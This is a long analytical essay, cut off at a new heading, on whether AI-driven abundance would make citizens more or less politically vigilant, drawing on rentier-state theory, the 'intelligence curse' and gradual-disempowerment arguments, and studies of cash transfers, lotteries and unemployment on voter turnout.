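### Why rich democracies have turned against their own institutions

Since the 2010s, authoritarian-leaning parties and leaders have gained ground in some of the world's richest countries, which looks like evidence against the prosperity view. Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk, among others, have argued that younger generations are losing faith in democracy. Alexander and Welzel (2018) reply that in earlier decades, too, young people were more disaffected than their elders, and that they tend to grow out of it. This is a fair answer about the young, but older people cast much of the vote for these parties.

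Inglehart and Norris argue that the people who support such parties are mainly reacting against cultural change. In data from 32 European countries, all five of the cultural attitudes they tested predicted support, but only one of five economic measures did. But they attribute the growth in that vote to falling economic security. The economies of rich countries kept growing, but nearly all the gains went to people at the top. They argue that insecure people unite behind strong leaders. Schmitz (2022) adds that values in rich democracies have become more liberal overall but have changed more slowly among the lower classes, which has increased alienation between classes.

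The argument is plausible, though Inglehart and Norris call their conclusions tentative because they lack long-run data on the populist vote. One of their own examples is hard to reconcile with it. The Danish People's Party rose from 7% of the vote in 2004 to 27% in 2014, which they link to the Great Recession, but Denmark has one of the world's most generous welfare states. Perhaps Danes felt less secure than they were, or perhaps immigration was the main cause. If every authoritarian turn in a rich country counts as proof that people there felt insecure, the theory can't be refuted. Testing it properly would require measuring security before the vote.

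### What the view predicts for AI

If this view is right, people who worry less about money will ask more of AI developers on safety and fairness, and will want more say over which systems companies build. Suppose an AI system rejects a woman's application for a flat without giving a reason. If she has plenty of money, the refusal does her little harm. On the comfort view, she would shrug and find another flat, whereas on the prosperity view she would be indignant at having had no say, and would have the time to do something about it. David Vogel's work on business power links the wave of US business regulation around 1970 to public confidence in the economy, which suggests that people can make such demands of companies as well as governments.

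Prosperous citizens who demand more might still watch the wrong things. Inglehart and Norris write that postmaterialism became "its own grave-digger", because arguments about values crowded out arguments about who gets what. In the manifestos of parties in thirteen Western democracies, non-economic issues overtook economic ones around 1983 and stayed ahead while inequality rose. A secure public could fight hard over how chatbots talk about religion and hardly notice that three companies own all the best models.

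The prediction also depends on most people sharing in the gains. Inglehart and Norris expect what they call "Artificial Intelligence Society" to be a winner-takes-all economy unless governments redistribute the proceeds. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn of a loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weakened democracy can do less about inequality. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, claims that people take part more when they believe they are getting a fair share, but gives no data. Solt (2015), in *Economic Inequality and Nonviolent Protest*, used four waves of the European Social Survey and found that greater inequality reduced peaceful protest among everyone below the top fifth of incomes. A boom that mainly enriched shareholders could therefore make most of the public less likely to protest, even if it didn't make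 them comfortable.

Even a broad gain in prosperity might not make citizens more demanding if they thought they could lose it. Inglehart's theory is about people who take survival for granted, and a family living on $60,000 a year in AI dividends can't do that if the next legislature might abolish the payments. By his reasoning, the family could still behave like an insecure one despite being well off.

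## The view that citizens lose leverage when the state no longer needs them

On the leverage view, governments look after citizens mainly when they need them. Citizens do the work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and they can refuse to. If AI systems did most of the work and taxes on AI profits funded the government, refusing would do rulers very little harm, however comfortable or restless people were. A legislature would then have little reason to keep paying families AI dividends.

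Suppose taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue, and half of all workers strike for a month. Counting only those taxes, the government loses half of one-twelfth of 80%, or about 3.3% of its revenue for the year. If taxes on wages supply only 10%, the same strike costs it about 0.4%. The strikers then have less financial leverage, even if they are just as angry and well informed.

### States that live on oil

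Political scientists worked out this argument by studying oil exporters, mostly in the Middle East. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) traces the modern idea of the rentier state to Hussein Mahdavy, whose 1970 study of Iran described states that receive substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Rent here means income from owning something valuable, such as an oilfield, rather than from work.

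Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became Egypt's prime minister, narrowed the definition of a rentier state in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). He required that the rent come from abroad and dominate the economy, that the government be its main recipient, and that only a few people take part in producing it. The Arab oil states fitted this definition well, since oil supplied more than 90% of their budgets but no more than 2 to 3% of the workforce produced or distributed it.

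A government in this position hardly needs to tax anyone, and it has a great deal to give away. Kuwait bought land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to market value. The Gulf governments offered free or nearly free schooling and health care, and gave jobs to most citizens who wanted one. The budget became a list of spending promises. Beblawi thought that people who paid virtually no taxes were "far less demanding in terms of political participation".

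His co-editor Giacomo Luciani explained why such a government can neglect its own economy. A government that taxes businesses and wages has a reason to help them grow, because its revenue grows with them. A government that lives on oil does not gain revenue this way, so Luciani concluded that it needs no economic policy and that "all it needs is an expenditure policy" (quoted in Gray, *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*).

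The idea that taxation leads to representation comes from early modern England and France, where, on the usual account, subjects demanded a say when monarchs tried to raise money from them. Ross cites a modern parallel in Jordan, where one scholar found that a fall in foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s led to more pressure for representation. But he also quotes John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation had ever had this effect in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no push for democracy.

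Rentier state theory claims that citizens who receive benefits and pay no tax ask for less, and that rulers can ignore what citizens ask for. The first claim is close to the comfort view. Beblawi gives an extreme example from Kuwait's stock market bubble of the early 1980s, when people stopped discussing politics and talked almost only about share prices. The leverage view needs only the second claim, which Gray thinks the early theorists exaggerated. Gulf rulers have had to respond to unemployment and Islamist opposition, and politics in the region became somewhat more open during the oil boom of the 2000s. In his account, these rulers escape democratic accountability but still need most people to tolerate them.

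The Gulf also shows that being needed is not enough to give people leverage. Foreign workers made up the core of the productive workforce in Beblawi's account, but political rights belonged to citizens, many of whom produced very little. A foreign worker who complained could presumably be sent home and replaced. If so, leverage depends on being hard to replace, and workers could start to lose it as soon as an AI system could do their jobs, even before employers made the switch.

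### From oil to AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays. They argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening revolt. AI that replaces labour removes the financial reason. A government that collects little from wages gains nothing financially from educating future workers, so it has less reason to fund schools, even if parents still want human teachers. Drago and Laine call this loss of the incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

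Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and has a long-term reason to develop other industries because the oil may run out. AI could replace the officials and soldiers as well, and because it keeps improving, the state would have less reason to develop other industries.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that covers culture and the economy as well as the state. They distinguish deliberate means of control, such as voting, from the influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have "little incentive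 to ensure citizens' representation". This can happen without anyone planning it, because each government hands more work to AI to avoid being overtaken by rivals that do.

The comparison with oil is inexact because Beblawi required the rent to come from abroad, and taxes that the US government collected from OpenAI would be domestic. He thought domestic rent could not last without a vigorous domestic economy, and therefore a productive class. But if AI did most of the work, a country could have a vigorous economy without a large productive class, and his reason for requiring foreign rent would no longer apply.

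A more important difference is that AI developers, unlike an oilfield, can lobby. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few developers would depend on them much as it now depends on workers, and the developers could threaten to invest less or move abroad. If leverage follows revenue, they would gain the leverage that citizens lost, and their payments would fund the regulators who inspect them.

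That outcome is not inevitable. Boucoyannis, in *History Teaches That Taxing the Wealthy Gives Them a Stake*, argues that the usual story about English taxes is misleading and that constitutional government grew out of a state strong enough to demand large contributions from its most privileged people. By that reasoning, heavy taxes on AI companies could coexist with healthy democracy, provided the state could compel the companies to pay rather than having to coax them.

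### Neglect or generous dependence

Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring, governments to cut public spending and most people to lose the ability to support themselves. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind countries that did not. If they are right, most people would be poor, and the question of what abundance does to their vigilance would not arise.

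Oil states have differed, however, in how well they provide for their citizens. Drago and Laine borrow a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, where public services expanded rapidly, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money.

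Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of most Gulf monarchies to fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone for long in an autocracy with advanced AI, because better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

If an AI-funded state did pay generously, the harm would be dependence instead of poverty. Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people materially well off even after they lost power, but they warn against relying on "any arrangement where you have no power". Kulveit and colleagues call a milder version of this outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich in absolute terms while their influence shrinks. They add that redistribution would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. Someone whose whole income came from the government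 might hesitate to join a protest against it. Legal ownership of the income could reduce that risk, which is one argument for public wealth funds.

### Watching closely and being ignored

On the leverage view, citizens could lose influence over the state while staying as vigilant as ever. They could read about AI every day, fill public hearings and vote out one government after another without much changing what any government did. Surveys of vigilance therefore can't test this view. Researchers would have to compare public demands with government decisions and check whether the gap widened as the state relied less on taxing wages.

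If a legislature ignores the public on AI today, that is not good evidence for the theory, because the state still needs those people's work and taxes. Lobbying, or the low priority voters give AI at elections, would be a better explanation. According to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. They suggest watching for AI-related revenue to approach the proportions found in resource-rich states, such as Norway, which gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%.

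Comfort could still matter during the transition. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth to hide people's loss of influence. People might therefore be most content in the years when strikes still gave them leverage, and notice the loss only after strikes had stopped working.

### Votes and courts

One objection is that votes do not depend on productivity. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and unemployed people can sue companies too. To win elections, parties must offer voters something, wherever the state's money comes from, and a windfall gives them more to offer. The political scientist Kevin Morrison found that non-tax revenue was associated with greater stability in both democracies and dictatorships, so such revenue does not seem to push democracies towards collapse.

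But a democracy can be stable without being responsive. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country that still holds elections but where politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voters would choose the politicians but have little effect on the decisions. A government that no longer needed people's cooperation would also have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties.

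A government would need more than an automated economy to take the more drastic step of cancelling elections or defying the courts. As long as people staff the police and the army, a president who lost an election and refused to leave would need thousands of them to obey him. Kulveit and colleagues treat the ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders as a separate check on the state. AI that took over policing and fighting would remove that check. This seems a more direct danger to elections than a change in who pays the taxes.

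Drago and Laine agree that institutions have inertia but expect economic incentives to outweigh it eventually. They cite the historian Ian Morris's finding that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal. Even if Morris is right about farming, his evidence does little to show whether institutions would take ten years or several generations to change after AI replaced most workers.

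### Pensioners

Retired people contribute little labour, yet they are among the most powerful groups in rich democracies. In the United States in 1996, public spending was more than $21,000 for each person aged 65 or over, compared with less than $4,000 for each person under 25. Between 1950 and 1996, older people's share of the population grew by a factor of 1.6, while the share of national income spent on federal programmes for the retired grew by a factor of seven. *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 2003), which reports these figures, argues that retirees are powerful because they do not work. A working nurse divides her political effort between issues that affect nurses and issues that affect people her age, but once she retires she can put all of it into pensions and health care.

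Britain's "triple lock", introduced in 2010, is a more recent sign of this power. It raises the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%. The free-market group FEE calls it a political straitjacket.

This is good evidence that people can defend a government payment without producing anything. It suggests that AI dividends, once people had them, might be harder to abolish than Drago and Laine fear. But pensioners live among workers, and the state still needs the workers. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin report that special payroll taxes finance 97% of the pension programmes they studied, and that 85% of the programmes pay more to people who paid more tax. Pensioners can say they earned the money, and workers have a reason to support a scheme they expect to use. People who had never held a job could not say they earned their dividends, and a state without many workers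 would lack the support that workers give to pensions.

The advantage may also depend on other people having jobs. If nobody worked, no one would have a job to distract them from defending the dividend, so no group of citizens would stand out as single-minded. A public focused on defending its dividend might also watch the size of the payment closely but ignore how safely the companies funding it built their systems.

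### Norway, Kuwait and inherited institutions

Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains one of the world's strongest democracies. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and an active press before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, except those that were already fairly democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2007), who followed Norway and other producers over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, are among those who doubt that oil has any general effect on democracy.

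Norway had an established parliament and courts before its oil boom, which is encouraging for the United States and Europe because they would enter an AI boom in the same position. But about 70% of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, so Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and the government still needs them to. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large windfall, but not whether one can survive when the government no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes.

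Elections and pensions in today's rich democracies took shape while states needed people's labour, and states still need it. Their success so far is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if that need ended. They might still survive, because institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them.

Kuwait comes closer to a test. It set up an elected parliament in the 1960s, when it was already exporting oil, and Gray contrasts that parliament's activism with the near-absence of democratic institutions in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Kuwaiti citizens kept challenging ministers although they paid almost no tax, so people can keep making demands without the leverage that paying taxes gives them. But the parliament survived only as long as the ruler tolerated it. Emirs suspended it more than once, and in May 2024 the emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the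 constitution for up to four years. Kuwait was never a full democracy. Voters in a full democracy would have more ways to resist such an order, at least while the police and the army were made up of people who could refuse to carry it out.

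## Does extra income change how much people take part in politics?

Richer people vote more than poorer people in most Western democracies, especially in the United States, even though an hour spent queuing to vote costs them more in lost earnings. If money itself makes people vote, AI dividends should raise turnout, as the prosperity view predicts. But the gap may be due more to people's backgrounds than to their money. Ojeda (2018) found that the turnout gap between rich and poor grows substantially once researchers count people's economic history as well as their current income, so some of the causes of voting probably date from long before people start earning.

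Researchers can partly separate the effect of income from that of background by comparing official records over time. Schafer and colleagues (2021), in *Making Unequal Democracy Work*, matched individual tax records with voter rolls for four elections between 2004 and 2013 in a large municipality in northern Italy. Such records avoid a common problem with surveys, where some people claim to have voted when they didn't. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, cite the Italian study for the idea that income itself can raise turnout. But someone whose income rises may also have finished a degree, got married or moved to an area where more people vote, so money that people receive by chance provides a better test of income's effect.

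### A thousand dollars a month

OpenResearch, an American non-profit, ran the most direct test. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Illinois and Texas, and randomly chose 1,000 of them to get $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 got $50 a month, mainly to keep them answering the researchers' questions. The trial's advance plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, excluded people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the money could have made them lose that support.

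An extra $12,000 a year was a big change for households whose income averaged a little under $30,000, but it partly replaced earnings. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients' other income fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group's. After also subtracting the $600 a year paid to the control group, recipients had about $9,600 a year more than that group.

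In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that extra income had no effect on political participation or engagement. Their registration and turnout data came from official records. David Broockman told the podcast *Why Is This Happening?* that the effect on turnout was a "pretty precise zero", and that recipients neither knew more about politics nor followed more political news.

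Broockman and colleagues report that the trial can rule out an effect as large as the ordinary correlation between income and turnout would suggest. But if each person had a 50% chance of voting, turnout in groups of 1,000 and 2,000 people would often differ by 2 percentage points by chance, and occasionally by almost 4. Adjusting for how often people had voted before would narrow that range, but the trial could still easily miss a true rise of 1 or 2 points.

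The researchers also interviewed 156 participants about every six months. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024), recipients almost universally said the money had not changed their political participation. Those who had become more active usually gave other reasons. One woman had met a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic and started going to events with her. Another recipient had given up on politics: "I've decided that my personal peace is more important". This resembles the private contentment Constant worried about, but the cash probably didn't cause it, since disengaged people in the control group gave much the same reasons, including anger, disillusionment and exhaustion.

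Trust in government and support for democracy did not change either. On the comfort view, satisfied people should become less suspicious of those in power, but the people in this trial did not. They were hardly living in abundance, though, since even with the payments a typical household had only about $40,000 a year.

Recipients did come to like their state's governor slightly more, although they knew the government had nothing to do with the money. The effect was small, and larger in Illinois than in Texas. Broockman put the shifts on questions of this kind at 1 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Recipients also felt a little warmer towards their own racial group and towards others, so OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood may be kinder to everyone, including politicians. If that is right, a governor could gain a little goodwill from an AI boom they did nothing to cause.

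There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, even though they worked slightly less on average. Broockman tentatively suggests that people who used the money to get ahead credited their own effort.

### Lottery winners, twins and homeowners

Lotteries can make people much richer than the trial did. *Pocketbook Politics* compared Swedish winners of large prizes with similar people who had not won. The winners were no more likely to vote in national elections or to run for office, and their children were no more politically active. The winners became more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. The money seems to have changed what they wanted from politics but not how much they took part.

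In *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, Geys and Sørensen (2025) used the random timing and size of lottery wins in Norway and found that a win in the years just before an election made people only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to vote. They concluded that most of the usual link between income and turnout is not causal. The OpenResearch trial was too small to detect such an effect reliably, so the two results do not really conflict.

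A third Scandinavian study, *Do the rich ditch politics?* (2025), compared identical twins in Sweden who had ended up with different amounts of wealth. Rich Swedes vote more than poor ones, but when the study compared twins, it could not detect any effect of wealth on voting. The effect on other civic participation may even have been negative. This is one of the few hints in the research that wealth draws people away from more time-consuming kinds of politics. The evidence is weak because people reported their own civic activities and wealth was not randomly assigned. For example, a twin who focused on her career instead of the residents' association might well end up both richer and less active.

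Evidence from American homeowners suggests that financial hardship reduces voting, whereas the comfort view also assumes that hardship keeps people alert. McCartney (2021), in *Does Household Finance Affect the Political Process?*, found that a 10% fall in local house prices lowered turnout among homeowners with mortgages by 1.6 points on average. The drop was larger among those deepest in debt, and there was no effect among renters. Liu, McCartney and colleagues, in *Household Finance Shapes Political Participation*, found that homeowners who refinanced their mortgages between 2009 and 2012 were more likely to vote in 2012 than similar borrowers who did not refinance, mainly when their payments fell a lot.

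So people in financial trouble seem to withdraw from politics more than they rebel, at least in elections. An AI dividend that cleared people's debts might raise turnout somewhat among those who were struggling, but it would presumably raise it less among households that were already secure.

### Money that arrives in childhood

The clearest positive effect comes from a study of families in rural western North Carolina, some of them Eastern Cherokee. Researchers began following the children in 1993. About halfway through the first eight years, a casino opened on the Cherokee reservation, and the tribe began sharing part of the profits among all its adult members, regardless of income. Families who were not members got nothing. Akee, Copeland and colleagues later looked up both the parents and the children in public voter files (*Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting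 Behavior*, 2018).

The payments averaged about $4,700 a year in 2000 dollars. They had no effect on whether parents voted, however poor the family had been, and the estimates were precise. The children were 13 to 17 when the payments began. Those from initially poorer homes became 8 to 20 percentage points more likely to vote as adults, depending on their age and the measure of voting, while the likelihood of voting did not change for those from better-off homes.

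Akee and colleagues doubted that the children voted more because they had copied their parents, since the parents were not voting more. Changes in the mothers' education or work did not seem to explain it, and neither did families moving out of state. The researchers found some evidence that the money helped more of the children finish high school on time, and perhaps helped them develop social skills.

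*The Effect of a Booming Local Economy in Early Childhood* found a similar result in a study of Norway's oil boom. Children whose families benefited from the boom were about 4 percentage points more likely to vote as adults, according to a published summary. The money reached whole communities, so the boom resembles general abundance more closely than a lottery win does. But this also makes it harder to tell why more of the children went on to vote, because local governments also spent more and the children's peers may have influenced them.

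These results fit Inglehart's expectation that prosperity changes politics through the people who grow up with it, although Akee and colleagues point to schooling and social skills rather than values. The difference matters for AI because, if money raises turnout by keeping teenagers in school, a dividend might do less in a country where few teenagers expect to need qualifications. The Swedish lottery study is also hard to reconcile with the childhood explanation, since parents' winnings made no difference there. Perhaps Sweden already gives poor children much of what the casino money bought in North Carolina, but the lottery study does not test that.

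### Payments from the state in Alaska and Finland

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the money arrives about a month before the November elections. Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, used difference-in-differences to compare the change in Alaska's turnout with the change in the rest of the country. The first dividend raised turnout in 1982 by 8.3 percentage points in the simplest version and by 18.2 in the full model, which adjusts for things like population, unemployment and economic output.

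Loeffler's estimate is suspect because it more than doubles when the model changes. Most of the increase appears when Loeffler adjusts for population and output per person. In the model, rising output in those years is associated with lower turnout, and Alaska was having an oil boom. The model therefore probably predicts that Alaskan turnout would have fallen without the dividend, so the estimate would include that predicted fall as part of the dividend's effect. But whether an oil boom would have lowered turnout is close to the question the study is meant to help answer.

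A more basic weakness is that only one state introduced a dividend. Anything else that raised turnout in Alaska in November 1982, such as a close race or a divisive ballot measure, would look like an effect of the money. The standard error on the 8.3-point estimate is only 0.7 points, but standard errors calculated this way are usually much too small when only one state received the treatment. The data also include only two elections before the dividend, which provide little evidence of how turnout was already changing.

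Loeffler's claim of "compelling evidence" that the effect lasted almost twenty years seems too strong. In the state-level data, turnout was 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average up to 2000. But in survey data on more than a million individuals, adjusted for state economic conditions, the estimate for the same period falls to 0.7 points and is no longer statistically significant.

Another approach uses changes in the size of the dividend, which rises and falls with the fund's returns. James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, found that a 10% larger payment, about $190, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 points, or roughly 7 points per $1,000. This is within the range of Loeffler's estimates, 4.3 to 7.6 points per $1,000, but the studies cover the same state and many of the same elections. Alaska held only eleven elections for governor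 between the first dividend and 2025.

Both studies suggest that extra income affects political participation most among people with low incomes, although Loeffler uses education as a stand-in for income. But James and colleagues find the effect mainly among young people, while Loeffler finds it stronger among older people.

Evidence from an earlier Alaskan programme suggests the opposite. Before the dividend existed, the state made cash payments to older people who had lived there for at least 25 years. According to Loeffler's summary, a 2020 study by Mahdavi found that applicants admitted to the programme before the 1976 election were less likely to vote. Mahdavi argues that they put their own consumption ahead of their interest in politics, which is almost exactly what the comfort view predicts. But the sample was fairly small, and older long-term residents are an unusual group, so this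 result is weak evidence by itself.

In a 2017–2018 experiment, Finland gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. The control group, more than 170,000 other unemployed people, received about the same amount in ordinary benefits, but they lost the benefit if they found a job and risked sanctions if they stopped looking for one. Hirvonen and colleagues found that the unconditional payment raised turnout in municipal elections by about 3 percentage points, from 36%. The effect persisted in national elections after the payments had ended.

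Turnout rose among people who stayed unemployed and had no more money than before, but not among those who found a job and whose income went up. Hirvonen and colleagues urge caution about this comparison, because people who find work differ from people who don't. Still, it suggests that turnout rose because people were paid without having to answer to an official. In surveys, recipients also expressed more trust in political institutions and more confidence that politics could respond to them.

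### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main estimates. "Points" are percentage points of turnout.

| Study | Payment | Who paid | Effect on turnout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broockman and colleagues | $1,000 a month for three years | A non-profit | None found |
| *Pocketbook Politics* | Large prizes | A lottery | None found |
| Geys and Sørensen | Prizes of varying size | A lottery | +1.6 to 1.9 points |
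| Akee and colleagues | About $4,700 a year | The tribe, from casino profits | Parents: none. Children from poorer homes: +8 to 20 points |
| Loeffler | About $300 to $2,000 a year | The state of Alaska | +8.3 to 18.2 points in 1982 |
| Hirvonen and colleagues | €560 a month, in place of a similar benefit | The Finnish state | About +3 points |

The size of the payment does not explain the pattern. Loeffler's lowest estimate is that each $1,000 added 4.3 points to turnout. At that rate, the $12,000 a year in the OpenResearch trial should have added more than 50 points, but it had no detectable effect. Either the Alaskan estimates are much too high, or Alaskans were responding to something other than the extra spending money.

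Broockman's explanation is that it matters who pays. People who get a benefit from the government may realise that they have a stake in what it does. He cites Oregon, where turnout seems to have risen among people who won access to public health insurance in a lottery. Recipients in his own trial knew that their money came from a private source. The casino study also fits this explanation. The tribe paid the parents, but the study measured their voting in presidential and midterm elections, so it would not have detected any new interest in how the tribe was run.

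In Finland, the state supported both groups but stopped checking up on one of them, so income alone may not explain the result. Loeffler suggests something similar for Alaska, where nobody has to prove that they are poor and some writers call residents shareholders in "Alaska Inc." On this reading, a payment makes people more likely to vote when it treats them as full members of the community, whatever the amount.

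That would help turnout, but not necessarily vigilance. Loeffler also thinks some people vote to give something back, and the Finnish recipients became more trusting. Someone who votes because she feels the state has treated her well may be less inclined to suspect it of going easy on the AI companies that fund her dividend. If so, the same payment could raise participation and lower distrust, and a study that counted only votes would miss the second effect.

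Timing may explain some of Alaska's apparent effect. A cheque that arrives four weeks before polling day reminds people of the state government in a way that a monthly bank transfer from a charity doesn't. But the Finnish effect outlasted the payments, so a well-timed reminder can't be the whole explanation.

The main age difference in how people respond to extra income is between children and adults. Akee and colleagues suspect that adults' voting habits are largely fixed by the time the money reaches them, and the results from the OpenResearch trial and the Swedish lottery are consistent with that. Among adults, the Alaskan studies have conflicting results on whether older or younger people respond more.

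### From these payments to general abundance

None of these studies tested a gain that was large, permanent and available to everyone. OpenResearch told its recipients from the start that the money would stop after three years, which gave them good reason to pay for something like a car or a course and otherwise live much as before. The casino payments were open-ended, but they went only to members of one tribe, and most people in the region got nothing. Alaska's dividend reaches almost everyone, but it has never been enough to live on.

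Researchers generally expect extra income to matter less for voting as people get richer, and the results for the Cherokee children fit that expectation. An AI dividend might therefore narrow the turnout gap between rich and poor over a generation while hardly affecting people who were already comfortable. On the comfort view, however, those people would begin to drop out of politics beyond some level of security. Testing this would require studying people who had become very well off. The closest examples are winners of large Swedish lottery prizes, who kept voting at the same rate as everyone else.

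Turnout is also a weak test of the comfort view, since voting takes little time. Apart from the OpenResearch trial and the comparison of twins, these studies offer almost no evidence on whether richer people still go to hearings, write to officials or follow what companies do.

A lottery winner in Gothenburg can also rely on neighbours who still have to worry about money. She may lose interest in local politics, but she still reads a newspaper written by reporters who need their salaries, and canvassers whose party wants change still visit her. If AI made all of them financially secure at once, some of the reporters and canvassers might lose interest too, and she would have less encouragement to keep voting.

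## Does free time go to public life or to entertainment?

AI might affect people's free time as well as their income. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial worked almost as much as before, but an AI-driven boom could greatly lengthen or shorten working hours. A boom means overtime for electricians while companies are building data centres, but it could mean a three-day week for nearly everyone if AI systems later do most of the work. Longer and shorter hours might have opposite effects on political vigilance. The effect also depends on how people use any hours they gain, because someone who spends them on games may vote as often as before but know less about the candidates.

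### Booms that keep people busy

The best evidence on booms that bring more work comes from *Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout* (Charles and Stephens, 2012), which uses data on turnout, earnings and employment in American counties from 1969 to 2000. Counties with more jobs and higher pay had higher turnout. But compared with other counties in its state, a county's turnout in elections for governor fell when its jobs and pay rose from one election to the next.

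To check that the labour market was the cause, they used the oil shocks of the 1970s. War and revolution in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, so American oil and coal companies hired more people, and the counties where those industries were large gained most. Local politics had not caused these gains. In the counties most dependent on oil, the estimates imply that the swing from boom to bust changed turnout in elections for governor by 5.5 to 6.3 percentage points, when average turnout was 43%. In the biggest coal counties, it changed turnout by a little over 3 points. They detected no change in turnout in presidential elections.

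People in busier counties also left more of the ballot blank. When employment rose, the gap widened between the number of people who voted for president and the number who voted for Congress on the same day. These people were already at the polls, so a lack of time to get there can't explain the gap. Charles and Stephens think busy people lack information. Nearly everyone hears about a presidential race, but finding out what a candidate for the state legislature stands for takes some effort.

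They tested this explanation with surveys that interviewed the same Americans in two successive presidential election years. If someone had gained a job between the two elections, the interviewer was about 10 points less likely to rate her as well informed about politics. She was also about 8 points less likely to have followed the campaign through at least three of four media (television, radio, newspapers and magazines). This evidence is weaker than the county figures, because a person who has just started a job may also have just left college or moved house.

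Contentment could also explain the lower turnout, as the comfort view would suggest. Charles and Stephens reject this explanation because they would expect people with a grievance to vote in the most prominent election, so presidential turnout should also have fallen when grievances eased. Their argument is reasonable, but contented voters might still vote for president out of habit and leave the lesser contests blank.

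Whichever explanation is right, turnout fell in elections that matter for AI, because governors and state legislators make most of the binding American rules on AI developers. A construction boom could draw attention away from them, though the effect would probably be modest. A 6% rise in local employment, which is fairly large, lowered turnout in elections for governor by about 2 percentage points. The estimates for state legislatures point the same way but are less reliable, because the energy shocks predicted local employment less well in that sample.

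### People who lose their jobs

People out of work vote less than people with jobs, even though they presumably have more free time. *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (Aytaç, Rau and Stokes, 2018) examined twenty US elections between 1974 and 2014, using a government survey with about 112,000 interviews per election. In eighteen of the elections, unemployed people were significantly less likely to say they had voted than similar people with jobs.

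The political scientist Steven Rosenstone found in 1982 that people who had just lost their jobs voted less than workers in the 1974 election, while the long-term unemployed voted about as much as workers. He thought the newly unemployed were too busy with tasks such as applying for benefits. Aytaç and colleagues object that losing a job also frees about forty hours a week, and that unemployed Americans spend more time than workers on television, family and sleep.

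Time-use figures cited by Charles and Stephens support the objection. Unemployed Americans watched television for 201 minutes on an average weekday, compared with 106 for people with jobs, and they watched more at weekends too. The difference adds up to about 40 hours a month. A monthly two-hour council meeting would take up a twentieth of that, so lack of time can hardly explain their absence.

Aytaç and colleagues think the reason is emotional. People who lose a job when few others have lost theirs tend to blame themselves and withdraw. When unemployment is high, opposition candidates blame the government for it, and some of the jobless become angry enough to vote. Accepting his party's nomination in 1992, with unemployment at about 7.5%, Bill Clinton said "jobs" thirteen times. Four years later, with unemployment below 6%, his challenger, Bob Dole, said it twice. When unemployment was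 low, the recovery in turnout that Rosenstone found among the long-term unemployed almost never appeared. In an experiment with 700 unemployed Americans before the 2016 election, those who read a statement blaming politicians for unemployment became angrier and more willing to vote.

If this is right, workers whom AI replaces a few at a time may quietly drop out of politics, while a sudden wave of layoffs would give some candidate a reason to speak for them. But unemployment is a poor guide to a life of leisure, because unemployed people lose income and often self-respect along with their working hours. Someone living on an AI dividend among others doing the same might feel no shame. *The Welfare State, Turnout, and the Economy* (1992), which covered 29 countries, found that economic adversity raised turnout where welfare states were least or most developed and lowered it in between. Generous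 support might therefore keep people politically active after they lose their jobs, though the study's national figures don't identify the extra voters.

### Hard times and everyone else

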